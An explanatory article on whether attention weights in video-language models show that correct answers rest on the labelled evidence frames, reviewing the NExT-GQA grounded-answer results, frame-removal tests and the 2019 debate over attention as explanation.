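# Attention on irrelevant frames in correct video answers, and whether attention analysis can show grounding

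## How a video model answers a question and what its attention weights record

In video question answering, a system answers a question about a video clip, either in free text or by picking one of several options. Most current systems are video-language models, which are neural networks that take video frames and text as input and produce text. Inside these networks, a mechanism called attention moves information between parts of the input using numerical weights, which researchers can record and plot against the frames of the video. For some datasets, researchers can also compare the weights with the labelled segment, the stretch of video that annotators have marked as holding the evidence for each answer.

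A model often gives the right answer while its attention weights peak on frames outside the labelled segment. Those frames are irrelevant only in the sense that they fall outside it. Some researchers conclude that such answers do not rest on the relevant part of the video. Others hold that attention weights cannot show whether they do, and a third group holds that they can if the weights are taken from a few well-chosen places in the network. Judging between these views requires knowing what the weights are and how many decisions an analyst makes in turning them into a curve over the frames.

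### From video to answer

In a 40-second example clip, a woman comes into a kitchen, puts some milk away, closes the fridge and picks up a cup. The question is what she picks up after closing the fridge, and annotators have marked seconds 20 to 30 as the evidence.

Software first samples frames from the clip, and the sampling method varies. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a dataset for evaluating video editing, ran the open model Qwen3-VL at two frames per second, GPT-5 at one frame per second with a written time label on each frame, and InternVL3.5 on 32 evenly spaced frames regardless of the video's length. In a ten-minute video, 32 frames are almost 19 seconds apart, so the model may receive no frames from a labelled five-second segment.

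Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a good example because several attention studies from 2026 use it. Alibaba has since released the weights of a newer model, Qwen4, in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). In Qwen3-VL, a vision encoder turns the frames into grids of feature vectors, and a small network merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A token is the unit that a language model processes, a vector that represents a piece of text or, here, a patch of the picture. A written timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" precedes each group of frames. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) describes a set-up in which two consecutive frames share one timestamped step of at most 196 visual tokens. With that set-up, the kitchen clip yields 80 frames, 40 steps and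 up to 7,840 visual tokens, compared with perhaps a dozen tokens for the question.

So the shortest time an attention weight can single out in this model is one second. Researchers tend to speak of frames anyway. *TimeLens* (2025), which describes the same pairing in the older Qwen2.5-VL, counts two merged frames as one.

*An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (Gou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design, in which the visual tokens come first and the question's tokens follow. The sequence passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. A mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the question's tokens can draw on every frame, but the frames' tokens cannot draw on the question.

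The model first processes all the frames and the question together in one pass (prefill). It then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding), adding each token to the sequence before computing the next. The first answer token comes from the final layer's output at the last position of the prompt. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the model has therefore fixed it by the end of prefill, and any attention computed at the letter's own position comes too late to influence it.

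### The attention formula

Each layer contains several heads, parallel attention units with their own weights. From every token a head computes three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the output that the head produces at $i$, are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

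where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Gou and colleagues give the same rule in matrix form, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d} + M)\,V$, in which the mask $M$ adds minus infinity to the score of every later position and so brings its weight to zero.

The weights in a row, which are all the weights one position assigns, sum to one because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights. An attention weight is a share, so it doesn't show how well a token matched the query in absolute terms. The weights also have to sum to one when nothing in the video is relevant to the question.

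That unit covers text as well as video. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) sums the weights on visual tokens, averages the total over each layer's heads, and describes a familiar pattern, where the visual share is high in the first few layers and then falls sharply. The pattern depends on the task. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found the decline on a general visual benchmark, but the share stayed high through the middle and deep layers on questions that require reading text in an image.

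The second half of the formula multiplies each weight by a value vector. The weight alone doesn't show what that vector contains or what later layers do with it. Doubts about attention as an explanation start from this limitation.

Some recent models do not have attention weights in every layer. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B lists 32 layers, and only every fourth one uses ordinary attention. The other 24 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry information forward in a running state of fixed size and, as *TokenGate* (2026) notes, have no attention weights. An attention map of this model therefore covers only a quarter of its layers. The missing layers may matter less than their number suggests. *Just MLPs* (2026) erased an image's net contribution to the running state in all 24 of them and saw only a limited effect, whereas stopping the text from attending to the image in just two of the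 ordinary layers lowered scores substantially on two benchmarks. However, the experiment used still images, and the running state could well matter more for video. In another design, described in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), patch tokens never enter the text sequence, and the text draws on them through separate gated layers.

### From millions of weights to one number per frame

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL has 36 layers with 32 heads in each, 1,152 heads in all. For a single text position and 7,840 visual tokens, that makes about nine million weights. A curve over the kitchen clip needs 40 numbers. Post-hoc attention analysis, which takes the weights from a model that has already answered and changes nothing in it, has to get from the one to the other. A simple recipe is

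$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|H|\,|R|} \sum_{h \in H} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in F_t} A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Here $F_t$ is the set of visual tokens in frame $t$, $R$ is a set of text positions, and $H$ is a set of heads from one or more layers. The analyst has to choose $R$ and $H$.

The choice of layers affects the result of an attention analysis. Gou and colleagues blocked all attention from text to video after roughly the first 60 per cent of layers and found no significant loss of accuracy across several models and benchmarks, but blocking it in certain intermediate layers greatly reduced accuracy. An average over all layers therefore includes many whose attention to the video has little effect on the answer.

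Analysts have even more freedom in choosing text positions. They can measure attention from the words of the question, the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the answer. A model such as Qwen3.5, which by default writes out its reasoning before it answers, adds hundreds more options. In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, Du, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied the related task of stating when an event happens. They found that words like "a" spread their attention almost evenly over the video, whereas words like "exercising" concentrate it. In their examples, attention from question tokens during prefill peaks on the right interval, but attention from answer tokens during decoding peaks elsewhere.

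Their comparison of recipes used a procedure that picks an interval from an attention curve, crops the video to it when the first answer looks unreliable, and has the model answer again. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true intervals, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without attention, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.4. With five selected heads, a plain average over the question's tokens raised this to 59.8, the last prompt token to 61.2, and an average that favours words with concentrated weights to 61.9. With every head included, the last of these recipes scored 57.5, which is lower than the score without attention. These scores are for the whole procedure, including the second answer, so they measure the quality of the curves only indirectly.

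Summing and averaging attention over a frame's tokens rank the frames identically if every frame has the same number of tokens. The rankings can differ if a method prunes redundant tokens, which can leave one frame with fifty tokens and its neighbour with five. Du and colleagues also correct each attention curve using the curve from a blank video, because the first visual tokens receive high attention weights whatever the question.

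Even a small example can support either conclusion. The weights below are invented examples for one text position and two heads, over a four-frame video.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Head B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Average of the raw weights | **0.21** | 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.60 |
| Average after rescaling each head's video weights to sum to one | 0.38 | 0.09 | **0.43** | 0.09 | – |

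Averaging the raw weights ranks frame 1 highest, while rescaling them first ranks frame 3 highest. If the labelled segment contains only frame 3, the same model run counts as attention on the evidence with rescaling, but as attention on an irrelevant frame without it. Both methods are defensible. Raw averaging favours heads that draw heavily on the video, while rescaling counts every head equally, including those that barely draw on it. *Buried in Textual Debt* averages raw weights over heads, and Du and colleagues rescale each head's curve before combining them.

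### Two meanings of grounding

Researchers call an answer grounded when it rests on the relevant part of the video, but they use the word for two different things.

One is agreement with the labelled segment, which means that the segment the model names, or the peak of its attention curve, falls in the same place. In TVQA, a dataset of questions about television series, the labels are the time spans annotators thought necessary for choosing the correct answer.

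The other is reliance, which means that the answer depends causally on the frames. Suppose the kitchen model gives "a cup" a probability of 0.9. If blanking seconds 20 to 30 lowers that to 0.3, the answer relied on those frames. If the probability stays at 0.9, the model could do without them, and the answer may not have relied on them at all.

Agreement with the labelled segment and reliance on the video can each occur without the other. The model may get its answer from a cup standing on the counter at second 5, which is in the video but outside the labelled segment. Or it may name seconds 20 to 30 as its evidence even though it would have answered "a cup" without the video, because people in kitchens often pick up cups.

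For agreement there are two standard measures. Let $P$ be the predicted segment and $G$ the labelled one. Then

$$\text{IoP} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

IoP, intersection over prediction, is the fraction of the prediction that lies inside the labelled segment. IoU, intersection over union, divides the same overlap by the total time the two segments cover, so it also penalises a prediction for the evidence it misses. If the model predicts seconds 25 to 33 for the kitchen question and the labelled segment is seconds 20 to 30, the overlap is 5 seconds, the prediction is 8 seconds long and the union is 13 seconds, so IoP is 0.63 and IoU is 0.38. A prediction of seconds 25 to 26 would have an IoP of 1 but an IoU of 0.1.

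IoP is the more forgiving measure for question answering, where one good frame can be enough. It is used for the main results of NExT-GQA, a benchmark on which models answer many more questions correctly than they can support with a well-placed segment. Both measures compare only start and end times, so neither shows whether the model relied on the segment. To apply either measure to an attention curve, the curve must first be converted into a segment. Du and colleagues, for instance, keep the frames whose attention is above a set fraction of the peak, bridge short gaps, take the connected stretch with the largest total attention, and widen it slightly at both ends. The settings used in each of these steps affect the measured overlap.

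### Attention maps as support for a model

Before large video-language models, researchers often showed attention weights as evidence that a new design worked. In *Heterogeneous Memory Enhanced Multimodal Attention Model for Video Question Answering*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a network that computed one set of weights over the frames at each of three reasoning steps, so they had far fewer weights to summarize than a large model produces. They showed three examples with bar charts of the weights. In one, the early frames leave it unclear whether a man is cutting an onion or a potato, and the weights concentrate on later frames where the pieces are clearly onion. In their conclusion, they present such charts as a way to verify the network's "capability of understanding complex questions".

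Kim, Tang and Bansal (2020), in *Dense-Caption Matching and Frame-Selection Gating for Temporal Localization in VideoQA*, did much the same for a model trained on TVQA, and stated that the model answers correctly in all the attention examples they show. In one example, a detective searches a house downstairs and then goes upstairs. The frame-level attention map links a moment in the subtitles to a moment in the pictures. The map has no weights from the question to the frames, so it cannot show which frames the model drew on for the question.

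A reader of either paper can check by eye that the highlighted frames look sensible, but only for a handful of hand-picked successes. The pictures do not show how often the same models answered correctly with their attention weights concentrated on other frames, or whether any of the answers would have changed without the highlighted frames.

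## The case that correct answers often lack support in the relevant frames

In *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2024), Xiao, Yao and colleagues counted how often, across thousands of questions, models answered correctly while their attention weights peaked outside the segment labelled as relevant. These cases made up most of the correct answers in every model whose attention they analysed, and the researchers concluded that most of the models' answers did not rest on the relevant video content.

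Xiao and colleagues' first example is a home video in which a boy unwraps a present and throws the wrapping paper on the floor. They asked three models why he picked up a present and moved to the sofa, and why there is torn wrapping paper near the sofa at the end. One model had no access to the video, one had a single frame and one had 32 frames. All three answered the first question correctly ("unwrap it"), but anyone who knows what people do with presents could answer it without the video. All three got the second question wrong by choosing the option that a man tears the paper, although the evidence for both answers is in the same events.

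### A dataset with labelled evidence

To count such cases, the researchers needed to know which part of the video contained the evidence for each answer. They created NExT-GQA by adding labelled segments to the validation and test questions of NExT-QA, a dataset of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. They left out descriptive questions, such as what event a video shows, because the answers usually concern the whole video or are visible almost throughout. The remaining questions are causal ("why did the baby cry?") or temporal ("what did the girl do after she took the green ball?").

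Thirty undergraduates spent about two months marking the start and end times of the video evidence for each answer. At least two of them worked on each question, and a further check settled the final segment. They were told to mark the whole stretch that shows the answer, with enough context to understand the question. If the evidence appeared several times, they marked every occurrence, and if it was visible throughout the video, they dropped the question. Of 11,378 candidate questions, 8,911 were labeled, with 10,531 segments in total.

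The test set has 5,553 questions about 990 videos. On average, a labelled segment lasts 6.7 seconds and a video 39.5 seconds. About 90 per cent of the questions have a single segment, and the segments are spread fairly evenly over the beginning, middle and end of the videos. The training questions have no labelled segments, so they give a model the correct answers but not the location of the evidence.

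### From attention weights to a score

Xiao and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, which are much smaller and weaker than current video-language models. Some, such as Temp[CLIP] and VGT, are dual models, which process the video and the text in separate networks and pick the answer that best matches the video. The others, such as FrozenBiLM, are stacked models, which process video and text together in a single transformer. FrozenBiLM, which adapts a language model of about a billion parameters without changing that model's own weights, had the highest accuracy of the models in the attention analysis.

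Each model received 32 evenly spaced frames, about one every 1.2 seconds in a video of average length. Xiao and colleagues checked that 32 frames cover almost all the labelled evidence, so gaps in the sampling cannot explain their results.

For their post-hoc attention analysis, the researchers first took one weight per frame. For stacked models, this was the attention weight from the position that produces the answer, averaged over heads. For dual models, it was the weight the model gives each frame when combining the frames into one summary of the video. The researchers then scaled the weights to run from 0 to 1, smoothed them and found the peak. The predicted segment consists of the peak and the frames within ten seconds of it that have high enough weights.

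The researchers tuned the threshold for what counts as high enough on the validation set to get the best possible score, so the low scores are not due to a carelessly chosen threshold. However, they did not search for the heads that best locate the evidence, so a different method could still do better.

The main score, grounded-answer accuracy or Acc@GQA, is the share of all questions for which the model gives the correct answer and at least half of the predicted segment lies inside the labelled one:

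$$\text{Acc@GQA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_n = a_n]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{IoP}_n \ge 0.5]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat a_n$ is the model's answer, $a_n$ is the correct answer, and each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the kitchen example, suppose the model answers "a cup" and its attention peaks at second 5, which gives a predicted segment from second 4 to second 6. The labelled segment runs from second 20 to second 30. The answer counts towards ordinary accuracy but not grounded-answer accuracy.

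### The results and the researchers' explanation

FrozenBiLM answered 69.1 per cent of the test questions correctly, but its grounded-answer accuracy was 15.8 per cent. The best dual model, Temp[CLIP], answered 59.4 per cent correctly and had a grounded-answer accuracy of 15.2 per cent. Every model in the attention analysis answered more than half of the questions correctly, and none had a grounded-answer accuracy above 15.8 per cent.

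People did far better. On a tenth of the test questions, they answered 93.3 per cent correctly, and 82.1 per cent both correctly and with a well-placed segment. The labels are therefore not arbitrary, because other people mark similar places. The comparison with the models is imperfect, though, because the participants were trying to point to the evidence, whereas the models were not trained to make their attention weights do so.

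Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the answers to "language shortcuts or spurious correlations with irrelevant visual context". A language shortcut reaches the answer from the wording of the question and options, as in the example of the present. A spurious correlation links an answer to something in the video that tends to accompany it but does not establish it, such as a living room full of presents. On the dataset's web page, *NExT-GQA*, Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) say more cautiously that shortcuts "may" largely explain the models' accuracy.

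The researchers also tried Video-LLaMA, which uses a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its standard design mixes the frames together before they reach the language model, so an answer can't be traced directly to a frame. They changed the design to process 32 short stretches of video separately, then located the evidence using the model's prediction scores for each stretch rather than attention weights. On the validation set, this model answered 66.0 per cent of the questions correctly and had a grounded-answer accuracy of 15.5 per cent. A variant with simpler image features scored 63.3 and 15.6 per cent. The gap between answer accuracy and grounded-answer accuracy therefore isn't limited to attention weights or to the smallest language models, although prediction scores could be just as poor a guide to what the model used.

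Attention analysis isn't needed to tell which frames SeViLA uses, because one part of the model selects frames and another part answers using only those frames. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a set-up in which it selects 4 frames out of 32. Xiao and colleagues measured its accuracy at 68.1 per cent and its grounded-answer accuracy at 16.6 per cent. But they took the shortest span containing all the selected frames as the predicted segment, so an answer could fail the test even if three frames were inside the labelled segment and only one was at the other end of the video. The score therefore doesn't measure how many answers SeViLA reached without any frame from the labelled segment.

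Researchers still use grounded-answer accuracy. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) makes it the main metric, with the same IoP threshold, and *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports a score of 32.1 per cent for a newer system designed to find evidence as it reasons. The 2023 figures for unmodified models are therefore a poor guide to how well current systems can locate evidence. The argument that those figures show answers to be ungrounded matters more today, and it rests partly on three further tests.

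### What happens without the labelled frames

For the first test, BlindQA, Xiao and colleagues trained text-only versions of two models on the same questions. For the other two, they kept the video models but changed which frames they received. In PosQA all the frames came from inside the labelled segment, and in NegQA they all came from outside it. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Input | Temp[CLIP] | FrozenBiLM |
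|---|---|---|
| Frames from the whole video | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| Frames from inside the segment | 59.8 | 68.5 |
| Frames from outside the segment | 59.1 | 68.2 |
| Text only | 50.3 | 56.7 |

The text-only version of FrozenBiLM scored 56.7 per cent, while random guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent, so a large share of the questions can be answered from the wording alone. In a separate comparison on the original NExT-QA, a text-only model was right on 66 per cent of the questions that Temp[CLIP] got right and wrong on 79 per cent of those that Temp[CLIP] got wrong.

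This shows that shortcuts exist, but not that the video models used them. A text-only model has to learn to answer from the wording, whereas a video model might reach the same answer from the frames. Loginova and colleagues came closer to testing this by feeding black frames to models already trained on video. On NExT-QA, accuracy fell from 63.8 to 45.8 per cent for SeViLA, from 50.0 to 35.3 per cent for Video-LLaVA and from 44.8 to 30.6 per cent for Video-LLaMA, so each model kept about 70 per cent of its original accuracy. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested a broad range of newer frontier models without video and also found language biases throughout video benchmarks.

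FrozenBiLM's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when it received no frames from the labelled segment, and giving it only frames from the segment didn't help. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models' image features are too coarse to distinguish one frame of a video from another. They also suggest that FrozenBiLM may do slightly worse with only frames from the segment because such input differs from its training data.

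The models also seem to get nearly all of the benefit of video from frames outside the labelled segment. FrozenBiLM scored 12.4 points higher than its text-only version with frames from the whole video, and 11.5 points higher with frames from outside the segment. For Temp[CLIP], the gains were 9.1 and 8.8 points. Part of each gain may come from differences in training, since the text-only versions are separate models. The models may be exploiting spurious correlations in the frames outside the segment, as the researchers believe, or those frames may contain real evidence that the labels miss.

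These tests are better evidence of which frames a model relies on than the attention analysis, because they change what the model receives. But overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If switching from outside frames to inside frames corrected 300 answers and spoiled 283, accuracy would rise by only 0.3 points, the difference for FrozenBiLM. Some answers did change in this way, and the researchers analysed those questions separately.

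Loginova and colleagues also tested their three models on only the labelled frames. Accuracy was 59.1 per cent for SeViLA, 48.5 for Video-LLaVA and 43.7 for Video-LLaMA. All three models scored lower than with ordinary sampling, but on a different set of questions that excluded descriptive ones. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy was generally two to three points lower on the NExT-GQA questions than on NExT-QA as a whole, so the choice of frames may not explain the difference.

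### How many correct answers count as grounded

The introduction to *Can I Trust Your Answer?* states that only 16 per cent of FrozenBiLM's correct answers are grounded. This is a mistake, because grounded-answer accuracy is a share of all the questions, including those the model got wrong. The published figures give the share of correct answers directly:

$$\frac{15.8}{69.1} = 22.9\%$$

A well-placed attention segment accompanied 22.9 per cent of FrozenBiLM's correct answers. The same calculation gives 25.6 per cent for Temp[CLIP] and 88.0 per cent for the human participants. Grounded-answer accuracy can rise simply because a model answers more questions correctly, even if its attention weights locate the evidence no better than before.

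Models that answered more questions correctly did not place their attention better. Of the models in the attention analysis, FrozenBiLM answered the most questions correctly but had the smallest share of well-placed predicted segments. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it relies on the general knowledge in its language model. The difference could also come from the analysis, because they obtained frame weights differently for stacked and dual models.

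### Comparison with chance

Some attention peaks would land in the labelled segment by luck. The "Random" baseline always picks the same answer option and returns the whole video as its segment. Its grounded-answer accuracy is 1.7 per cent, so the models seem to do much better than chance, but partly because returning the whole video is a poor strategy under this measure. That strategy succeeds only when the labelled segment fills at least half of the video, which happens for 8.7 per cent of the questions.

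The same baseline gives a better estimate of chance. When the prediction is the whole video, IoP equals the fraction of the video inside the labelled segment. The baseline's mean IoP is 21.1 per cent, so an instant picked at random from the video would fall inside the segment about that often. The true figure is slightly higher, because the baseline counts only the longest segment when a question has several.

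Between 22.1 and 25.5 per cent of the models' attention segments had an IoP of at least 0.5. Most of the segments were evidently short, so they can fairly be compared with single instants. FrozenBiLM's mean IoP, 22.7 per cent, is almost the same as its share of segments with an IoP of at least 0.5, as one would expect if nearly every segment fell wholly inside or wholly outside the labelled one. Its mean IoU was 7.1 per cent, so even the well-placed segments usually covered a small part of the evidence.

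FrozenBiLM's attention therefore beat a random instant by about one percentage point, and the best dual model's by 4.4 points. If the researchers had kept FrozenBiLM's answers and replaced its attention peaks with random instants, the expected grounded-answer accuracy would have been

$$0.691 \times 0.211 = 14.6\%$$

compared with the 15.8 per cent they measured. Always choosing the middle of the video might do better than a random instant, since any segment longer than half the video includes the middle. Xiao and colleagues report no such baseline, so the models' real advantage over a simple guess may be smaller still.

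These numbers weaken the argument that misplaced attention means an answer is ungrounded. If a model ignored the labelled segment, its attention peaks could well fall there about as often as they would by chance. But the same would happen if the model used the segment and this way of averaging the weights didn't show it.

### Correct and incorrect answers compared

If the attention peak shows whether a model found the evidence, and the model needs the evidence to answer, then the peak should land in the labelled segment more often when the answer is correct. The published tables are enough to check this. For two unrelated events, the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, so the expected grounded-answer accuracy would be

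$$\text{Acc@QA} \times \text{IoP@0.5}$$

where Acc@QA is ordinary accuracy and IoP@0.5 is the share of all predicted segments with an IoP of at least 0.5. For FrozenBiLM, this is 0.691 × 0.221 = 15.3 per cent, close to the measured 15.8.

The share of incorrect answers with a well-placed segment can also be calculated from the tables. FrozenBiLM had a well-placed segment on 22.1 per cent of all questions. It had both a well-placed segment and the correct answer on 15.8 per cent of all questions, which leaves 6.3 per cent with a well-placed segment and a wrong answer. Since 30.9 per cent of all answers were wrong, 6.3 / 30.9 = 20.4 per cent of the wrong answers had a well-placed segment. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are results that Xiao and colleagues report, and the last three are calculated from them. All figures are percentages.

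| | Correct | Well-placed segment | Both | Both, if unrelated (calculated) | Well placed among correct answers (calculated) | Well placed among incorrect answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIOLETv2 | 52.9 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| VGT (RoBERTa) | 55.7 | 25.3 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| Temp[Swin] | 55.9 | 23.0 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Temp[BLIP] | 58.5 | 25.3 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
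| Temp[CLIP] (ViT-L) | 59.4 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 25.6 | 25.4 |
| FrozenBiLM | 69.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| Human participants | 93.3 | 86.2 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 |

Each model's attention peaks in the right place only slightly more often when its answer is correct than when it is incorrect. FrozenBiLM's gap of 2.5 points is about twice its standard error, even assuming that the questions are independent. People show a much larger gap, although the figure for their incorrect answers is based on fewer than 40 questions.

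A later model, CRA, fits the same pattern. *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025) reports that, in a post-hoc analysis, CRA's answers were correct 60.1 per cent of the time and its segments were well placed 26.7 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, both would occur together 16.0 per cent of the time, and the measured grounded-answer accuracy was 16.4 per cent.

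Some newer methods depend on a stronger relationship between correct answers and attention to the relevant frames. *APPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model partly by comparing the frames that its more and less successful responses attend to, on the assumption that the successful ones are more likely to focus on the correct frames. The results for the older models in the table give that assumption little support. Newer models may differ, since they write out their reasoning and the method tracks attention from the whole response.

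Attention weights could still be informative even if they are nearly independent of correctness. FrozenBiLM did almost as well without the labelled frames as with them, so attending to those frames could not have improved its accuracy much. Even a perfect record of which frames the model used would therefore be only weakly related to correctness. A fairer test would use questions on which the labelled frames affect the model's accuracy.

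### Questions that need the labelled frames

Xiao and colleagues picked out two groups of harder questions. The first contains the questions that the text-only model got wrong. The second, called GDQA, contains the questions from the first group that the video model got wrong with frames from outside the segment but right with frames from inside it. They then looked at the models' results on both groups with frames from the whole video. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

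| Model | Questions | Correct | Correct and grounded | Grounded among correct answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp[CLIP] | All | 59.4 | 15.2 | 25.6 |
| | Text-only model wrong | 35.7 | 9.7 | 27.2 |
| | GDQA | 23.0 | 10.8 | 47.0 |
| FrozenBiLM | All | 69.1 | 15.8 | 22.9 |
| | Text-only model wrong | 47.6 | 11.2 | 23.5 |
| | GDQA | 42.6 | 14.8 | 34.7 |

Removing the questions that a text-only model can answer hardly changes the grounded share, which rises by 0.6 points for FrozenBiLM. This counts against the idea that language shortcuts explain the misplaced attention. If the models attended to irrelevant frames mainly on questions they could answer without the video, removing the easiest of those questions should clearly raise the grounded share.

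On GDQA, the grounded share of correct answers rises from 26 to 47 per cent for Temp[CLIP] and from 23 to 35 per cent for FrozenBiLM. The questions were chosen without using attention weights, so if the weights were noise, there would be no obvious reason for the share to rise.

Overall, attention was only slightly better placed on these questions than on the full test set, with mean IoP about two points higher at 27.6 per cent for Temp[CLIP] and 24.6 per cent for FrozenBiLM. Mean IoP and the share of well-placed segments were almost equal on the full set, so mean IoP can stand in for that share in a rough estimate for the incorrect answers. By that estimate, Temp[CLIP] had a well-placed segment on about 22 per cent of the GDQA questions it got wrong, compared with 47 per cent of those it got right, and FrozenBiLM on about 17 and 35 per cent. So when the labelled frames matter to the answer,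 attention to them and correctness do seem to go together, which suggests that even this crude average over heads carries some information about what the model used.

The way the researchers selected the subset limits how far the result generalizes. They chose questions for GDQA based on how the models answered in three particular runs, so some may be close calls, on which almost any change of frames would alter the answer. The subset also includes only questions that the models answered correctly with inside frames and wrongly with outside frames, so the result cannot show what attention means for the many questions that a model answers correctly with either set. The table doesn't give the subset's size, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

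Differences in the length of the labelled segments could also produce the pattern. Suppose the segment fills 60 per cent of one video and 5 per cent of another. If 32 frames are evenly spaced, about 19 fall inside the segment in the first video, but only one or two in the second. On GDQA questions, frames inside the segment lead to the correct answer, so the model is more likely to be right about the first video. A randomly placed attention peak is also more likely to fall inside the segment in that video. Correct answers and well-placed peaks would therefore occur together even if the attention weights were random. Comparing correct and incorrect answers among questions whose segments fill a similar share of the video would help separate the two explanations, but the published averages do not allow that comparison.

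## The case that attention weights do not explain an answer

The attention results on NExT-GQA count against a model's answers only if the frames with high attention weights are the frames the model used. Researchers working on text models began testing the same assumption in 2019. In most of these tests, they changed a model's attention weights and found that its predictions often stayed the same.

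### Changing the weights of a trained model

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks with a single attention layer. A recurrent network processed the text in both directions and gave each word a vector that also reflected the surrounding words. The attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the network made its prediction from that average. The tasks included classifying texts and answering questions about them.

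Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but barely change the output (by at most 0.01 for text classification). In one example, a network gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the weights highlighted the word "waste". Adversarial weights that highlighted "was" instead gave the same probability, and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. Every dataset contained texts for which very different weights gave almost the same output, even when one word had originally received a very high weight.

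The arithmetic of these networks helps explain why. For a two-way classification, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the vector of word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each word in effect has a score, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. Suppose the recurrent network has spread a review's negative tone so evenly that every word scores between −4.6 and −4.4. Every possible set of weights then gives a probability between 0.010 and 0.012. Something similar can happen in a video, because moving weight between two frames with nearly identical vectors changes almost nothing.

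Attention weights mattered more when a few words were decisive. When a network predicted from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a handful of words strongly indicate the diagnosis. Attention also seemed more informative on the NExT-GQA questions that needed the labelled frames.

Jain and Wallace also compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in output when the word is left out. For film reviews, the average agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Without the recurrent network, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. They acknowledge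 that neither measure is a ground truth, and that many unimportant words could add noise to the comparison.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the final layer again. This usually changed the output more than removing a randomly chosen weight did, and in most of the exceptions the two effects were nearly equal. But in the vast majority of cases the predicted category stayed the same. This may be because texts often repeat their evidence. A question about sport, for example, may mention it in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the category.

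Serrano and Smith then removed one item after another until the predicted category changed. If attention ranks the items by importance, removing them in order of attention weight should change the category quickly. But in all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, removing items in order of gradient changed the category sooner at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention weight did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights are only a noisy predictor of importance. They tested only text classifiers, and none with the multi-head attention of current models.

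Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, without checking that the trained attention layer could produce them. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match, and it is not surprising that different weights can produce the same output. Such weights show that the network could have reached its prediction in another way, but they don't show how it did reach it. The paper concludes that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, which need not be the only one.

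If the cup in the kitchen clip is visible at both second 5 and second 25, a model could get its answer from either frame. A correct answer after its attention is moved to second 5 would not show that the model ignored second 25 originally.

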